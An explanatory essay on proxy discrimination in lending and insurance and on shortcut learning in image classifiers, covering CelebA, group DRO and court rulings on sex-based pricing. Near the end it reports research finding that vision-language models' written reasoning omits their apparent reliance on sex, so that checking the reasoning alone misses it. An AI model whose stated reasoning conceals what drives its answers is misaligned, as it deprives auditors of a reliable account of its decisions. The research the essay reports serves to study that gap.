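### Three accounts of a proxy

US law would treat scoring borrowers by race as disparate treatment. If postcode is a proxy for race, perhaps the bank's use of postcode in its model should count as disparate treatment too. Hellman sorts the existing answers to this question into three kinds and tests them on two cases.

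In the example called Unintentional Redlining, a bank's model is never given anyone's race, but it uses zip codes to predict repayment and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. The name refers to the mid-twentieth century, when many banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. In another example, Facebook Group, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's model charges more to members of an online support group for people with a genetic disease. The actual federal statute covers health insurers and employers, and state rules on life insurance vary.

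Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination statistically. A neutral practice that burdens a protected group becomes proxy discrimination when it is useful because of its connection with that group. One can test for this by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the suspected proxy still predicts the outcome. Membership of the Facebook group should stop predicting claims once the model includes people's genes, so it was a proxy for them. In Prince and Schwarcz's original version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have access to testing for gene variants linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Higher prices for its members would fall mainly on Black customers, but membership would probably predict claims just as well after race was added to the model. They conclude that the insurer is using a proxy for genes and that the effect on Black customers is a by-product.

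Hellman objects that this test misses Unintentional Redlining. Zip codes also correlate with wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment in a model that included race. Her objection depends on reading the account as requiring a proxy to be useful only because of its connection with the protected trait, but Prince and Schwarcz write that its usefulness derives "at least in part" from that connection. In the worked example, adding S reduces the postcode's weight from 0.11 to 0.05. The postcode is therefore a proxy if a proxy need only lose some of its predictive power, but not if it must lose all of it. On the first reading, the drop of 0.06 measures how much of a proxy the postcode is.

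The weaker requirement covers the case, but it needs a threshold, because almost any useful fact about a borrower will lose a little of its weight when race enters the model. Statistics can't supply that threshold. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), which develops software to detect proxies, uses a different statistical test, under which a proxy is something inside the model that is associated with a protected trait and also influences the output. Zip codes and the Facebook group would both qualify if the association were strong enough, but so would savings, even if race predicted default only because of savings.

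On a historical account, whether a trait is a proxy depends on how it came to pick out the people it does. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defends such an account in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman quotes it, a feature is a proxy when its use to select certain people results from a "causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. Zip codes fit this well, because discrimination by lenders and others helped to determine who lives where. Johnson holds that a proxy need not even correlate with the protected trait today, and calls the focus on correlation a red herring.

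This account handles Facebook Group badly, because people with a hereditary disease would look for others in the same situation even in a society that had never mistreated them. The account also applies broadly in lending. If past discrimination explains why a racial group has less savings, then a bank that measures savings directly is still using a proxy for race, even though a lack of savings is what makes repayment difficult. Someone might accept that result and say that the bank should have to justify relying on savings, but the result also means that collecting better data cannot solve the problem.

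The intentional account in US constitutional law comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on a state civil service exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, and nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it. Prince and Schwarcz describe similar reasoning about age in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), in which an employee said his company had fired him because his pension was about to vest. The Court said pension status could be a proxy for age if the employer chose it on the assumption that the employees it singled out would be older.

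On this account neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, because the bank and the insurer wanted only accurate predictions. Machine learning would almost never involve a proxy unless a person deliberately used a model to sort people by race or sex. The federal rule on credit discrimination issued in April 2026 takes the same approach. An honest bank can easily tell whether it is complying, but it refuses the 400 group members in the second postcode whatever its intentions.

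| | Zip code as a proxy for race | Facebook group as a proxy for genes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, if all the predictive power must come from the protected trait | No | Yes |
| Statistical, if some of it must | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | Yes | No |
| Intentional | No | No |

The statistical accounts also assume that race and postcode are separate, so that an analyst can divide 0.11 into two parts. Hellman discusses the philosopher Lily Hu, who argues that some of the facts correlated with being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is one of those facts, the 0.05 is not simply "the postcode's own effect". *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* makes a related point using the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India whose citizenship depended on whether he was white. The appeals court's question to the Supreme Court referred to his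 caste, ancestry and birthplace. Judges were using such facts to decide what someone's race was, and the article expresses doubt that programmers can remove the influence of race from them as though it were separate. The subtraction still has a practical use, since it shows how the model's predictions would change if the bank added its record of each borrower's race, but it doesn't settle how much of the disparity is "about race" in a wider sense.

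### A label that calls for scrutiny

Hellman thinks that people use the word "proxy" in all these ways and that nothing about the word makes one of them correct. She therefore treats the label as a reason to scrutinize a trait as closely as the protected trait itself. Calling something a proxy doesn't by itself show that using it is wrong, since even the use of race is occasionally justified.

What counts as a proxy then depends on the purpose of calling something a proxy. Hellman draws an analogy to proxy voting in a club. If Sarah appoints Paul to vote for her, he is her proxy, whether or not they have anything in common. If the club's president appoints someone for her, that person may have her vote under the rules but doesn't really stand in for her, because a vote is supposed to express the voter's own choice. Sarah's intentions therefore determine who her proxy is, and correlation is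 irrelevant. Similarly, deciding what counts as a proxy in discrimination requires knowing what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.

Philosophers disagree about what "because" means in definitions of discrimination. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring, but unconsciously rates Jamal's qualifications lower than Jane's because Jamal is Black. Jack has discriminated by race on the causal view, which requires only that race cause the worse treatment, but not on the reasons view, which requires that he take race as a reason. A lending model has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons view it will hardly ever discriminate by proxy. The causal view is compatible with all three accounts.

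Hellman combines the causal view with her account of demeaning treatment. A trait should count as a proxy for race if race helps to cause the outcome through it and if using it sends a demeaning message similar to that of using race itself. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley easily meets the equivalent test for sex, because most people know that Wellesley is a women's college. A college that prefers applicants whose parents have no degree is not using a proxy for race in her sense, even if it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip codes fall in between. The history of redlining matters to Hellman only because the public associates it with race. She considers zip codes a plausible proxy for race because that association affects what it means to refuse someone because of where they live.

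Unlike the statistical account, her test is harder to apply to the supermarket, or to an unnamed combination of hundreds of traits, than to the postcode. If few people know that a trait correlates with race, it is not obvious that using it is demeaning, even if it excludes exactly the same borrowers as the postcode.

Johnson thinks that what makes something a proxy doesn't depend on what anyone ought to do about it. Hellman disagrees, and argues that Johnson's method undermines this claim. Johnson tests the theory against cases that feel morally dubious, assuming that a significant connection with the protected group must explain the feeling. Hellman replies that the feeling may instead be a judgement about which traits deserve scrutiny. If so, Johnson has been describing a moral relationship.

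Johnson could answer that evidence for a fact need not be part of the fact. Pain is good evidence of an injury, but it isn't part of the injury, which a doctor can confirm with an X-ray. Likewise, a philosopher might use moral unease to decide where to look, and historians could then establish whether discrimination explains why a zip code picks out the people it does. This answers the charge that the theory must really be a moral one, but it helps less in choosing between theories. Facebook Group also makes people uneasy, even though the history there contains no discrimination. Johnson would have to say that the unease is misleading in that case, but a defender of the statistical account could say the same about zip codes.

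### When the model reconstructs race completely

With enough data, a model might recover all the predictive information that race would have provided. Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, ask whether using such a model would be as bad as using race openly. They write about courts that sentence offenders partly on a predicted risk of reoffending, but the argument also applies to loans. They call a combination of traits a perfect proxy if it captures the whole correlation between race and the outcome, so that adding race would not change how the model classifies anyone.

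Davies and Douglas think that whether using a perfect proxy counts as discriminating by race depends on what "on the basis of race" means. If the concept of race has to figure in the process, the model does not discriminate by race. If it is enough that a person's race caused the traits that led to the refusal, it may. They leave that question open and ask whether using a perfect proxy is wrong for the same reasons as using race itself.

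Suppose discrimination is wrong because it is unfair to judge people by things they can't control. A model that uses a perfect proxy for race will probably do this, but so will most other models, and taking race out doesn't clearly make the model fairer. If discrimination is instead wrong because it uses crude categories and ignores individual differences, a model with a lot of data does better than a simple scorecard, whether or not the data includes race.

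If discrimination is wrong because of its bad outcomes, the kind of outcome matters. A model that uses a perfect proxy for race refuses the same people as one that uses race openly, so both deepen existing disadvantages equally. But a borrower who doesn't know that the proxy model has reconstructed her race is less likely to feel humiliated by it. Davies and Douglas point out that this secrecy is a poor defence, because it also prevents the public from examining how an institution treats people.

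A perfect proxy for race can be better or worse for the group than an imperfect one. Suppose members of a group tend to have lower incomes but also closer families who help with payments. A model that picks up only the incomes will overestimate the group's risk, and a model that captures everything race predicts about repayment will correct the mistake. In the postcode example, the perfect proxy is worse for the group. The bank refuses 80% of the group when it uses postcode alone, and would refuse all of them if its model could completely reconstruct race.

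Davies and Douglas argue that the strongest reason to treat a perfect proxy for race like race itself is what using it expresses. They imagine a town, Springfield, whose people hate everyone from neighboring Shelbyville but have never been there. A visitor then discovers that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is Black, because earlier generations of white residents and economic hardship had driven Black families out of Springfield. The news spreads, and the hatred continues. Saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" now plausibly expresses contempt for Black people, even when the speaker is one of the few who haven't heard the news. This would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55% Black.

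Once it is widely known that a model has reconstructed membership in a racial group with a history of oppression, continuing to use it may be as disrespectful as using race directly. Davies and Douglas limit this claim to cases where the institution has made no effort to reduce the harm and members of the group reasonably see its conduct as indifference to past injustice. The argument depends on acts having a social meaning apart from anyone's intentions, which Eidelson and others dispute.

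Their definition of a perfect proxy covers two models that seem morally different. In the first, the bank combines data on supermarkets, surnames and browsing habits until the model can tell who belongs to the group. In the second, the bank records savings, and race no longer improves the predictions because savings were the reason race had predicted default. Each model contains a perfect proxy, because adding race would not change its predictions. But the Shelbyville argument applies only to the first model. The second lends to people with savings and refuses people without them, whichever group they belong to. Prince and Schwarcz's test separates the two models, because adding race to the data would make the supermarket data useless but leave savings as informative as before.

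When a model reconstructs race, Davies and Douglas doubt that deleting race from the data makes using the model any less wrong. Their doubt also weakens a common objection to correcting such models. Many correction methods require data on people's race, and critics say that using race to adjust a score is itself discrimination. But if the uncorrected model is already about as objectionable as one that uses race openly, a bank can't avoid the problem by leaving race out of the data.

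## A hair-colour classifier that relies on sex

The bank's model gave extra weight to postcode because race predicted something about repayment that the bank had not recorded. A model can also rely on a demographic trait even when the fact it is supposed to detect is visible in its data. The standard example is a network trained to detect blond hair in photographs of people.

### Blond men and waterbirds

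CelebA is a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for hair colour, sex and 38 other attributes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used 162,770 of the photographs to train ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, to classify people as blond or not blond. Few of the blond people were men, according to the counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

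| Training photographs | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2% |

The network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men, which is worse than random guessing. The 41.1% is its worst-group accuracy. To calculate this, researchers divide the test photographs by both the target and the suspected correlate, here hair colour and sex, and report the lowest accuracy among the resulting four groups.

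The same study found a similar failure unrelated to demographics. For a dataset called Waterbirds, the researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Just 56 of its 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land.

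### Information the network already had

A clear photograph shows a person's hair colour, so knowing their sex adds nothing to the prediction. In the bank's case, by contrast, race would have added predictive information that no training method could have recovered from the postcode alone.

Suppose, however, that a photograph is poorly lit, and that what can be seen of the hair is five times as likely if the person is blond as if they are not. By Bayes' rule and the counts above, the chance that the person is blond is 61% for a woman and 9% for a man. The best guess is therefore "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man, just as Phelps's employer made different estimates for two applicants with the same imperfect test score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of model, that relying on a correlation like the one between sex and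 hair colour can improve predictions on new data that resemble the training data.

Some reliance on sex could thus be rational for a network judged by its average accuracy. But unclear photographs can't explain most of the errors on blond men. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that a vision transformer, a newer type of network, was right 97.4% of the time on average and 94.1% of the time in its worst group after ordinary training on the same task. The photographs therefore contained enough information to classify blond men correctly, but ResNet50 failed to use it. It relied too heavily on a real correlation, like a bank that ignores Ruth's rent record.

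### How training produces a shortcut

Researchers call this kind of reliance shortcut learning, the name used in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a medical example, in which a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks showing which hospital had taken the X-ray, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

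The classifier relies on sex partly because ordinary training minimises the average error, and blond men are only 0.85% of the training photographs. A network could misclassify all of them and still be right 99.1% of the time. Treating a male face as evidence against blond hair makes predictions more accurate for the 66,874 men without blond hair and less accurate for the 1,387 with it.

Training also favours shortcuts. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Networks tend to learn features early if they are easy to compute and help with many photographs. Once those features have removed most of the error, little is left to drive the learning of harder ones. This tendency, called simplicity bias, helps to explain why one network identified wolves by the snow behind them.

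Simplicity bias explains the errors on blond men less well, because sex is not a simple feature of an image. A network has to infer it from beards, make-up, eyebrows and the shape of the chin. Delzer and Bender trained networks on several small datasets, in each of which only eight of the 800 training images belonged to the rare group. Worst-group accuracy was 1.0% when the correlate was the opacity of a watermark, 12.0% when it was the brightness of the background, and 40.6% when the task was hair colour and the correlate was sex. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that sex is harder for networks to exploit than a watermark.

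A large network can also memorise exceptions. By the end of training, ResNet50 correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training photographs in every group, including blond men, a group it often misclassified in new photographs. It could have fitted each of the 1,387 exceptions from incidental details of the picture, without learning a rule that works for other blond men.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain why a network might do this even though it could learn the right rule. For example, in Waterbirds, a network that classifies by the background has to memorise the 240 training photographs in which bird and background don't match. If a tenth of the birds were too small or too hidden to classify by their appearance, a network that classifies by the bird would have to memorise about 480.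 If training favours whichever solution needs less memorisation, the network will learn to use the background. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified linear model, where training settles on the smallest weights that fit all the data and each memorised example makes the weights larger.

The researchers then trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, giving each of the four groups equal total weight. The smallest network could not fit all the training photographs, and it misclassified 25.6% of new photographs in its worst group. The largest networks fitted every training photograph and had better average accuracy, but they misclassified more than 60% of new photographs in that group. Extra weight on photographs of blond men has little effect once a network has memorised them, because its error on them is already close to zero.

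The researchers got better results by randomly removing photographs until every group was as small as the group of blond men, which left 3.4% of the training set. Relying on a shortcut then no longer reduced the number of examples a network had to memorise. A large network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and its average error of 11.1% was about the same as that of the small network trained on the full set.

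### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Write θ for the network's weights, L_g(θ) for its average loss on the training examples in group g, and n_g/n for that group's share of the data. (The loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are.) Ordinary training, which is empirical risk minimisation, looks for the θ that minimises

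Σ (n_g/n) × L_g(θ),

where the sum runs over all the groups. Group DRO looks for the θ that minimises

max L_g(θ),

the loss of whichever group has the highest. Suppose one network has a loss of 1.00 for blond men and 0.05 for everyone else, while another has a loss of 0.10 for every group. Ordinary training favours the first, whose average loss is 0.058. Group DRO favours the second, because its highest loss is 0.10 instead of 1.00. The method is "distributionally robust" because a network with a low loss in every group will also have a low average loss on any mixture of those groups, including one with many more blond men.

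The training program keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the network more strongly in response to examples from groups with larger weights. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues found that this added less than 5% to the training time.

Group DRO did not improve accuracy on blond men under the usual training settings. Once the network had memorised the training photographs, its loss was close to zero in every group, which left almost no loss in the worst group for the method to reduce. The method worked only with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The researchers either penalised large weights much more heavily than usual or stopped training after a single pass through the photographs.

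| CelebA accuracy on new photographs | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Heavy penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Stopping after one pass | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone reduced accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't memorise every photograph will misclassify some, and under ordinary training those errors can fall on the rare kinds of photograph. With the heavy penalty, ordinary training classified 40.4% of the worst group correctly even among the training photographs, while group DRO classified 93.4% correctly.

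Simply giving small groups more weight also did fairly well when the researchers tuned the regularisation for each method. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.3%, against 88.9% for group DRO. On a language task, however, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO, which adjusts its weights during training, avoided this problem.

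Of 1,000 photographs with the same mix as the training set, about nine would show blond men. With the heavy penalty, switching to group DRO corrects at least four mistakes about them but adds about 27 about everyone else. Someone who counts all mistakes equally would not switch. The case for switching rests on a judgement that a classifier should not work well for most people by failing one group most of the time. The vision transformer's results suggest that a better network may avoid this trade-off.

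### Needing to know the groups

Developers who use group DRO have to suspect in advance that the network will rely on sex, and then record the sex of everyone in the training photographs, even though the finished classifier doesn't need this information. A bank that wants to correct a lending model without collecting data on race faces the same difficulty. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) observes that work in this area often doesn't make clear where the group labels come from.

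Even imperfect labels can help reduce a network's reliance on sex. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment but replaced the label for sex with a proxy, whether the person was wearing lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than with the correct labels but more than twice the 37.8% from ordinary training.

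Other methods try to find the groups automatically. Just Train Twice trains one network in the ordinary way, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely members of neglected groups, and gives those examples more weight when training a second network. More recent methods build on the same idea, but many still need some group labels. *ProME* (2026), for instance, doesn't use them in training but does use them in the validation set, the separate data developers use to compare versions of a model.

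Estimated groups can work almost as well as true ones. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested this on data in tables, which is how lenders usually keep their records. Across five datasets, its method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy with estimated groups and 73.7% with true ones. The method's performance fell in a different test, possibly because the estimated groups didn't match the groups that mattered.

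*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that group DRO prepares a model for changes in the size of each group but assumes that the people within a group stay much the same. If the blond men in new photographs look different from those in the training set, group DRO can lose some of its advantage, even when the labels are correct.

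### Which repairs hold up

Another repair takes less computation because it changes only the last layer of the network, which combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. Developers train the network in the ordinary way, then retrain the last layer on a separate set of photographs, ideally with equal numbers from each group. According to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), this works because ordinary training already produces adequate features for the rare groups. On this account, the network has learned to detect hair colour but its last layer gives too much weight to sex, so memorisation only partly explains the classifier's errors.

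Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new photographs were as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the benefit mainly to better balance between the groups. They found that retraining was no better than ordinary training when the imbalance stayed the same. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. One of them uses equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which alone raises the share of blond men on CelebA from 0.85% to about 2.9%.

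Balancing also requires enough members of the rare group. In Delzer and Bender's small version of the hair-colour task, with eight blond men in the training set, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.6% to 41.8%, and group DRO raised it to 43.0%. Both methods were somewhat disadvantaged, since the last layer had to be retrained on photographs the network had already seen, and group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut. But the lack of data would have been a problem anyway. The validation set contained two blond men, so a single photograph could change the measured accuracy on them by 50 percentage points.

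The most successful method in that test, counterfactual knowledge distillation, raised worst-group accuracy to 67.9%. It uses an image generator to alter each photograph until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the hair colour has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered photograph to the training set with its original label. For example, if making a blond woman's face more masculine changes the answer to "not blond", the altered picture is added as another blond person. The method needs no group labels, but it needs a reliable teacher. In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with only eight blond men would not have. They also tried an automatic tool that looks for shortcuts by grouping the parts of each image that influenced the network, but it couldn't separate men from women well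 enough to be useful on the hair-colour task.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start with a vision-language model, which has learned from millions or billions of captioned images, instead of training a classifier on one dataset. Such a model can classify hair without further training by checking whether a photograph matches a phrase like "a person with blonde hair" better than the alternatives. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models this way. The best had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2% on CelebA, slightly above what group DRO had achieved using labels for everyone's sex. But the roughly 85 models in the widely used CLIP family averaged only 71.0%.

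Making a model larger did not reliably help. Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size, and the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16 of them. Size also had almost no relationship with performance on UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to much larger commercial systems.

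Better training data helped more, but mainly on UrbanCars. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on that test, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. On CelebA, the averages were 78.0% and 77.7%. Filtering may therefore reduce models' reliance on scenery without reducing their reliance on sex.

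Vision-language models that answer questions in words also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested them on a wider range of misleading correlations, and the best model scored 37.9%.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) examined whether the reasoning that some of these models write out before they answer reveals this kind of reliance. It compared accuracy on photographs that fit the usual correlation, such as blond women, with accuracy on those that don't, such as blond men, then looked at the reasoning of models that did significantly worse on the second kind. On Waterbirds, the reasoning often cited the background as a reason for the answer. On CelebA, it often mentioned the person's sex, but never as a reason for the answer. The difference in accuracy doesn't prove that sex caused each error, since blond men's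 hair may also be harder to classify. But if it did, someone checking only the written reasoning would have found the reliance on background and missed the reliance on sex.

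## Pensions and car insurance priced by sex

The hair-colour network gave sex more weight than the photographs justified, but insurers can use sex without making that mistake. Women live longer than men on average, and young men have more car accidents than young women, so an insurer that considers sex predicts its costs more accurately than one that ignores it. Courts in the United States and the European Union nevertheless ruled against pricing by sex, for reasons other than inaccurate statistics.

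### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension fund for its 10,000 male and 2,000 female employees. The fund paid retired workers a monthly amount for life, which was the same for a man and a woman of the same age, seniority and salary. Mortality tables and the Department's own experience showed that the women would live a few years longer on average and so collect more payments. The Department therefore deducted 14.84% more from a woman's pay than from a comparable man's. One woman's contributions came to $18,171.40, including interest, while a man in her position would have contributed $12,843.53.

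The women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. They won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), even though both sides agreed that women as a class outlive men. Many women die sooner than the average man, and those women had taken home less pay throughout their careers with no compensating benefit in retirement. The Department couldn't know in advance who they would be, but the Court held that the statute protects individuals and not classes, so even a true generalisation about women did not justify disadvantaging a woman it didn't fit.

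The Department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would be subsidising women's pensions. The Court answered that Congress had already decided against sorting workers by sex, just as it had for race. A white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, but nobody could reasonably read Title VII as letting an employer set take-home pay by race. The Court added that people who share an insurance plan always subsidise one another, and that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. Employers commonly treat married and unmarried workers as the same risk, for example, although among American men aged 20 around 1950, married men could expect to live to 70.9 and divorced men to 60.6.

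The subsidy in Los Angeles would also have been small for each man, because there were five men for every woman. If all the employees earned the same, a single rate that raised the same total would have been about 2.5% above the men's old rate and 11% below the women's. Some of the men's extra contributions would have returned to their families, since the plan also paid benefits to surviving spouses and the men's wives were likely to outlive them. The Department also considered sex inconsistently. It charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, although considering sex there would have helped women.

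The Court did not make the Department refund the extra contributions, because the Department's administrators might reasonably have thought the charge was lawful and sudden liability for past practice could have endangered pension funds elsewhere.

Five years later the Court stopped employers from avoiding the ruling by offering pensions through outside companies. Arizona took equal contributions from men and women but offered them pensions from companies that paid women less each month. According to Education Week (1983), the lawyer for Nathalie Norris, who brought the case, put the difference at $34 a month, or about $8,000 by the age of 85. The U.S. Supreme Court (1983) ruled for Norris. Legal Momentum, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, quotes the holding that employers had to disregard sex when calculating benefits from all contributions made after the decision.

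### The European ban

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services generally barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits under new contracts. Member states could make an exception where sex was a determining factor in the risk, if accurate data supported the difference and the state published the data and kept them up to date. Belgium used this exception for life assurance. Test-Achats, a consumer organisation, and two men challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court asked the EU's court whether the directive's exception was valid.

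The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the exception on 1 March 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. The Council of the EU, which had adopted the directive, argued that men and women who pose different risks are not in comparable situations, so charging them different prices is not unequal treatment. The Court replied that whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question. The directive's stated purpose was to make premiums and benefits the same for both sexes, so it was based on the premise that men and women were comparable. An exception with no end date worked against that purpose and conflicted with the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The exception therefore lapsed on 21 December 2012.

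This argument is narrower than the one in Manhart, which explains what an individual woman could complain about. The European judges mostly held the legislators to a goal the legislators had chosen, and said the legislators could decide when to act on equality. The judgment offers little to persuade someone who doubts that insurers should ignore sex. But the European rule applies more widely than Manhart, which concerned only what employers may do to their workers. It covers private insurance generally, including car insurance.

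### Pricing without sex

The European Women's Lobby and AGE Platform Europe, which represents older people, called the ruling a victory for fairness. But charging men and women the same does not always help women. Women live longer on average, so they gain on pensions, which cost more to provide the longer the customer lives, but lose on life assurance, which pays out when the customer dies. They also lose on car insurance because they cause fewer accidents than men on average but now pay the same, as the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch observes in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026).

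If a car insurer doesn't use sex to set prices, men and women pay the same as long as nothing else in its data distinguishes them. But a lender that deletes race can recover much of that information from postcodes and shopping habits, and a car insurer could do something similar with occupation. Suppose that men cost an insurer €600 a year in claims and women €400, and that it has equal numbers of each, so a single price of €500 covers its claims. Suppose also that nine in ten builders are men, nine in ten nurses are women, and neither job affects how anyone drives. Builders will then cost €580 on average and nurses €420. If the insurer charges those prices, builders will pay €160 more than nurses, which is most of the €200 difference between men and women.

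A woman who works as a builder now pays €580. She would have paid €400 if the insurer had been allowed to ask her sex, and €500 if it had ignored both her sex and her job. Replacing sex with occupation would leave most builders and nurses paying about what they paid before the ban, and prices would be least accurate for people whose jobs are unusual for their sex.

Competition makes it hard for an insurer to avoid pricing by occupation. If it charges everyone €500 while a rival offers nurses €420, the nurses will leave, and the builders who remain will cost it €580 each. But the directive bans indirect as well as direct sex discrimination, so an insurer might have to justify using occupation. Under Prince and Schwarcz's test, occupation in this example is only a proxy for sex, whereas a courier's job probably predicts claims regardless of the courier's sex.

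The example shows that insurers had a reason to replace sex with occupation, but not whether they did. To check, a researcher would need quotes from before and after December 2012 for drivers who are identical except for their jobs. If insurers were making this substitution, quotes for mostly male jobs should have risen relative to quotes for mostly female ones. A remaining gap between men's and women's average premiums would be weaker evidence, because men and women may also differ in the cars they choose and how far they drive.

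An insurer can also measure driving directly. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) describes a Dutch company, Fairzekering, whose customers install a device that reports their location, speed and G-forces every minute. A careful young man can then earn a lower premium, much as recording borrowers' savings let the bank stop using postcode as a stand-in for race. Better data can still raise premiums for reasons other than careless driving. Kassam and Marino repeat a warning from the writer Cathy O'Neil that someone with a low-paid job and a chaotic schedule may pay more because they regularly have to drive through statistically unsafe neighbourhoods.

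### The case for generalising

Insurers that replace sex with data from a tracking device still generalise, since some people who brake hard never crash. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all judgement depends on them. If it were always wrong to disadvantage someone whom a true generalisation doesn't fit, insurers couldn't charge smokers more for life assurance, because some smokers live to 95. Anyone who objects to pricing pensions by sex therefore has to explain what is wrong with that particular generalisation.

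Schauer's argument is compatible with the result in Manhart, because Title VII names the traits that employers may not use. But his argument counts against treating the Court's statement about true generalisations as a complete moral principle, because applying it to every trait would rule out most insurance.

In *You Are Not Worth the Risk* (2014), the philosopher Vanessa Scholes tries to separate acceptable generalisations from troubling ones without relying on a list of protected traits. She imagines an employer who has 12 good applicants for five interviews and drops two because they smoke, having read that smokers are less productive on average. An employer who requires an engineering degree also relies on a correlation, but a degree shows something the applicant has done, whereas the smoking statistic is connected to the applicant only through a group. (Some philosophers go further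 and argue that group statistics are the wrong kind of evidence for judging a person.) Scholes thinks treating applicants as bundles of risk is somewhat degrading, particularly because work is so important to people's identity. The smokers must also give up a private habit, lie about it or lose their chance of the job.

She accepts the same treatment in insurance. Customers know that insurers work with group averages, and they choose to be treated as an average in exchange for protection. Few care much about their identity as policyholders. These reasons are much weaker in the two cases here. The Department deducted pension contributions from its employees' pay, so a woman could not avoid the higher charge by shopping around. Unlike the smoker, she could not reduce it by giving something up either. The charge also affected her as a worker, not just as an insurance customer. Drivers, too,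 have little choice where the law requires them to be insured. Scholes notes that some US states with compulsory car insurance have banned pricing by sex, which is usual in the industry.

Hinsch offers a more general defence in an earlier chapter, *Differences That Make a Difference*. He argues that everyone predicts what they can't observe from what they can, and that doing this to people is not wrongful in itself. It becomes wrongful discrimination when a social practice burdens people who share some trait and its benefits don't justify those burdens, counting everyone's interests equally. He thinks that if only one employer in town refused to hire women, the refusal would be objectionable but not discrimination in this sense, because the women could easily find work elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the case of the sexist employer, who seems to have discriminated even though the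 woman he fired soon found a better job.

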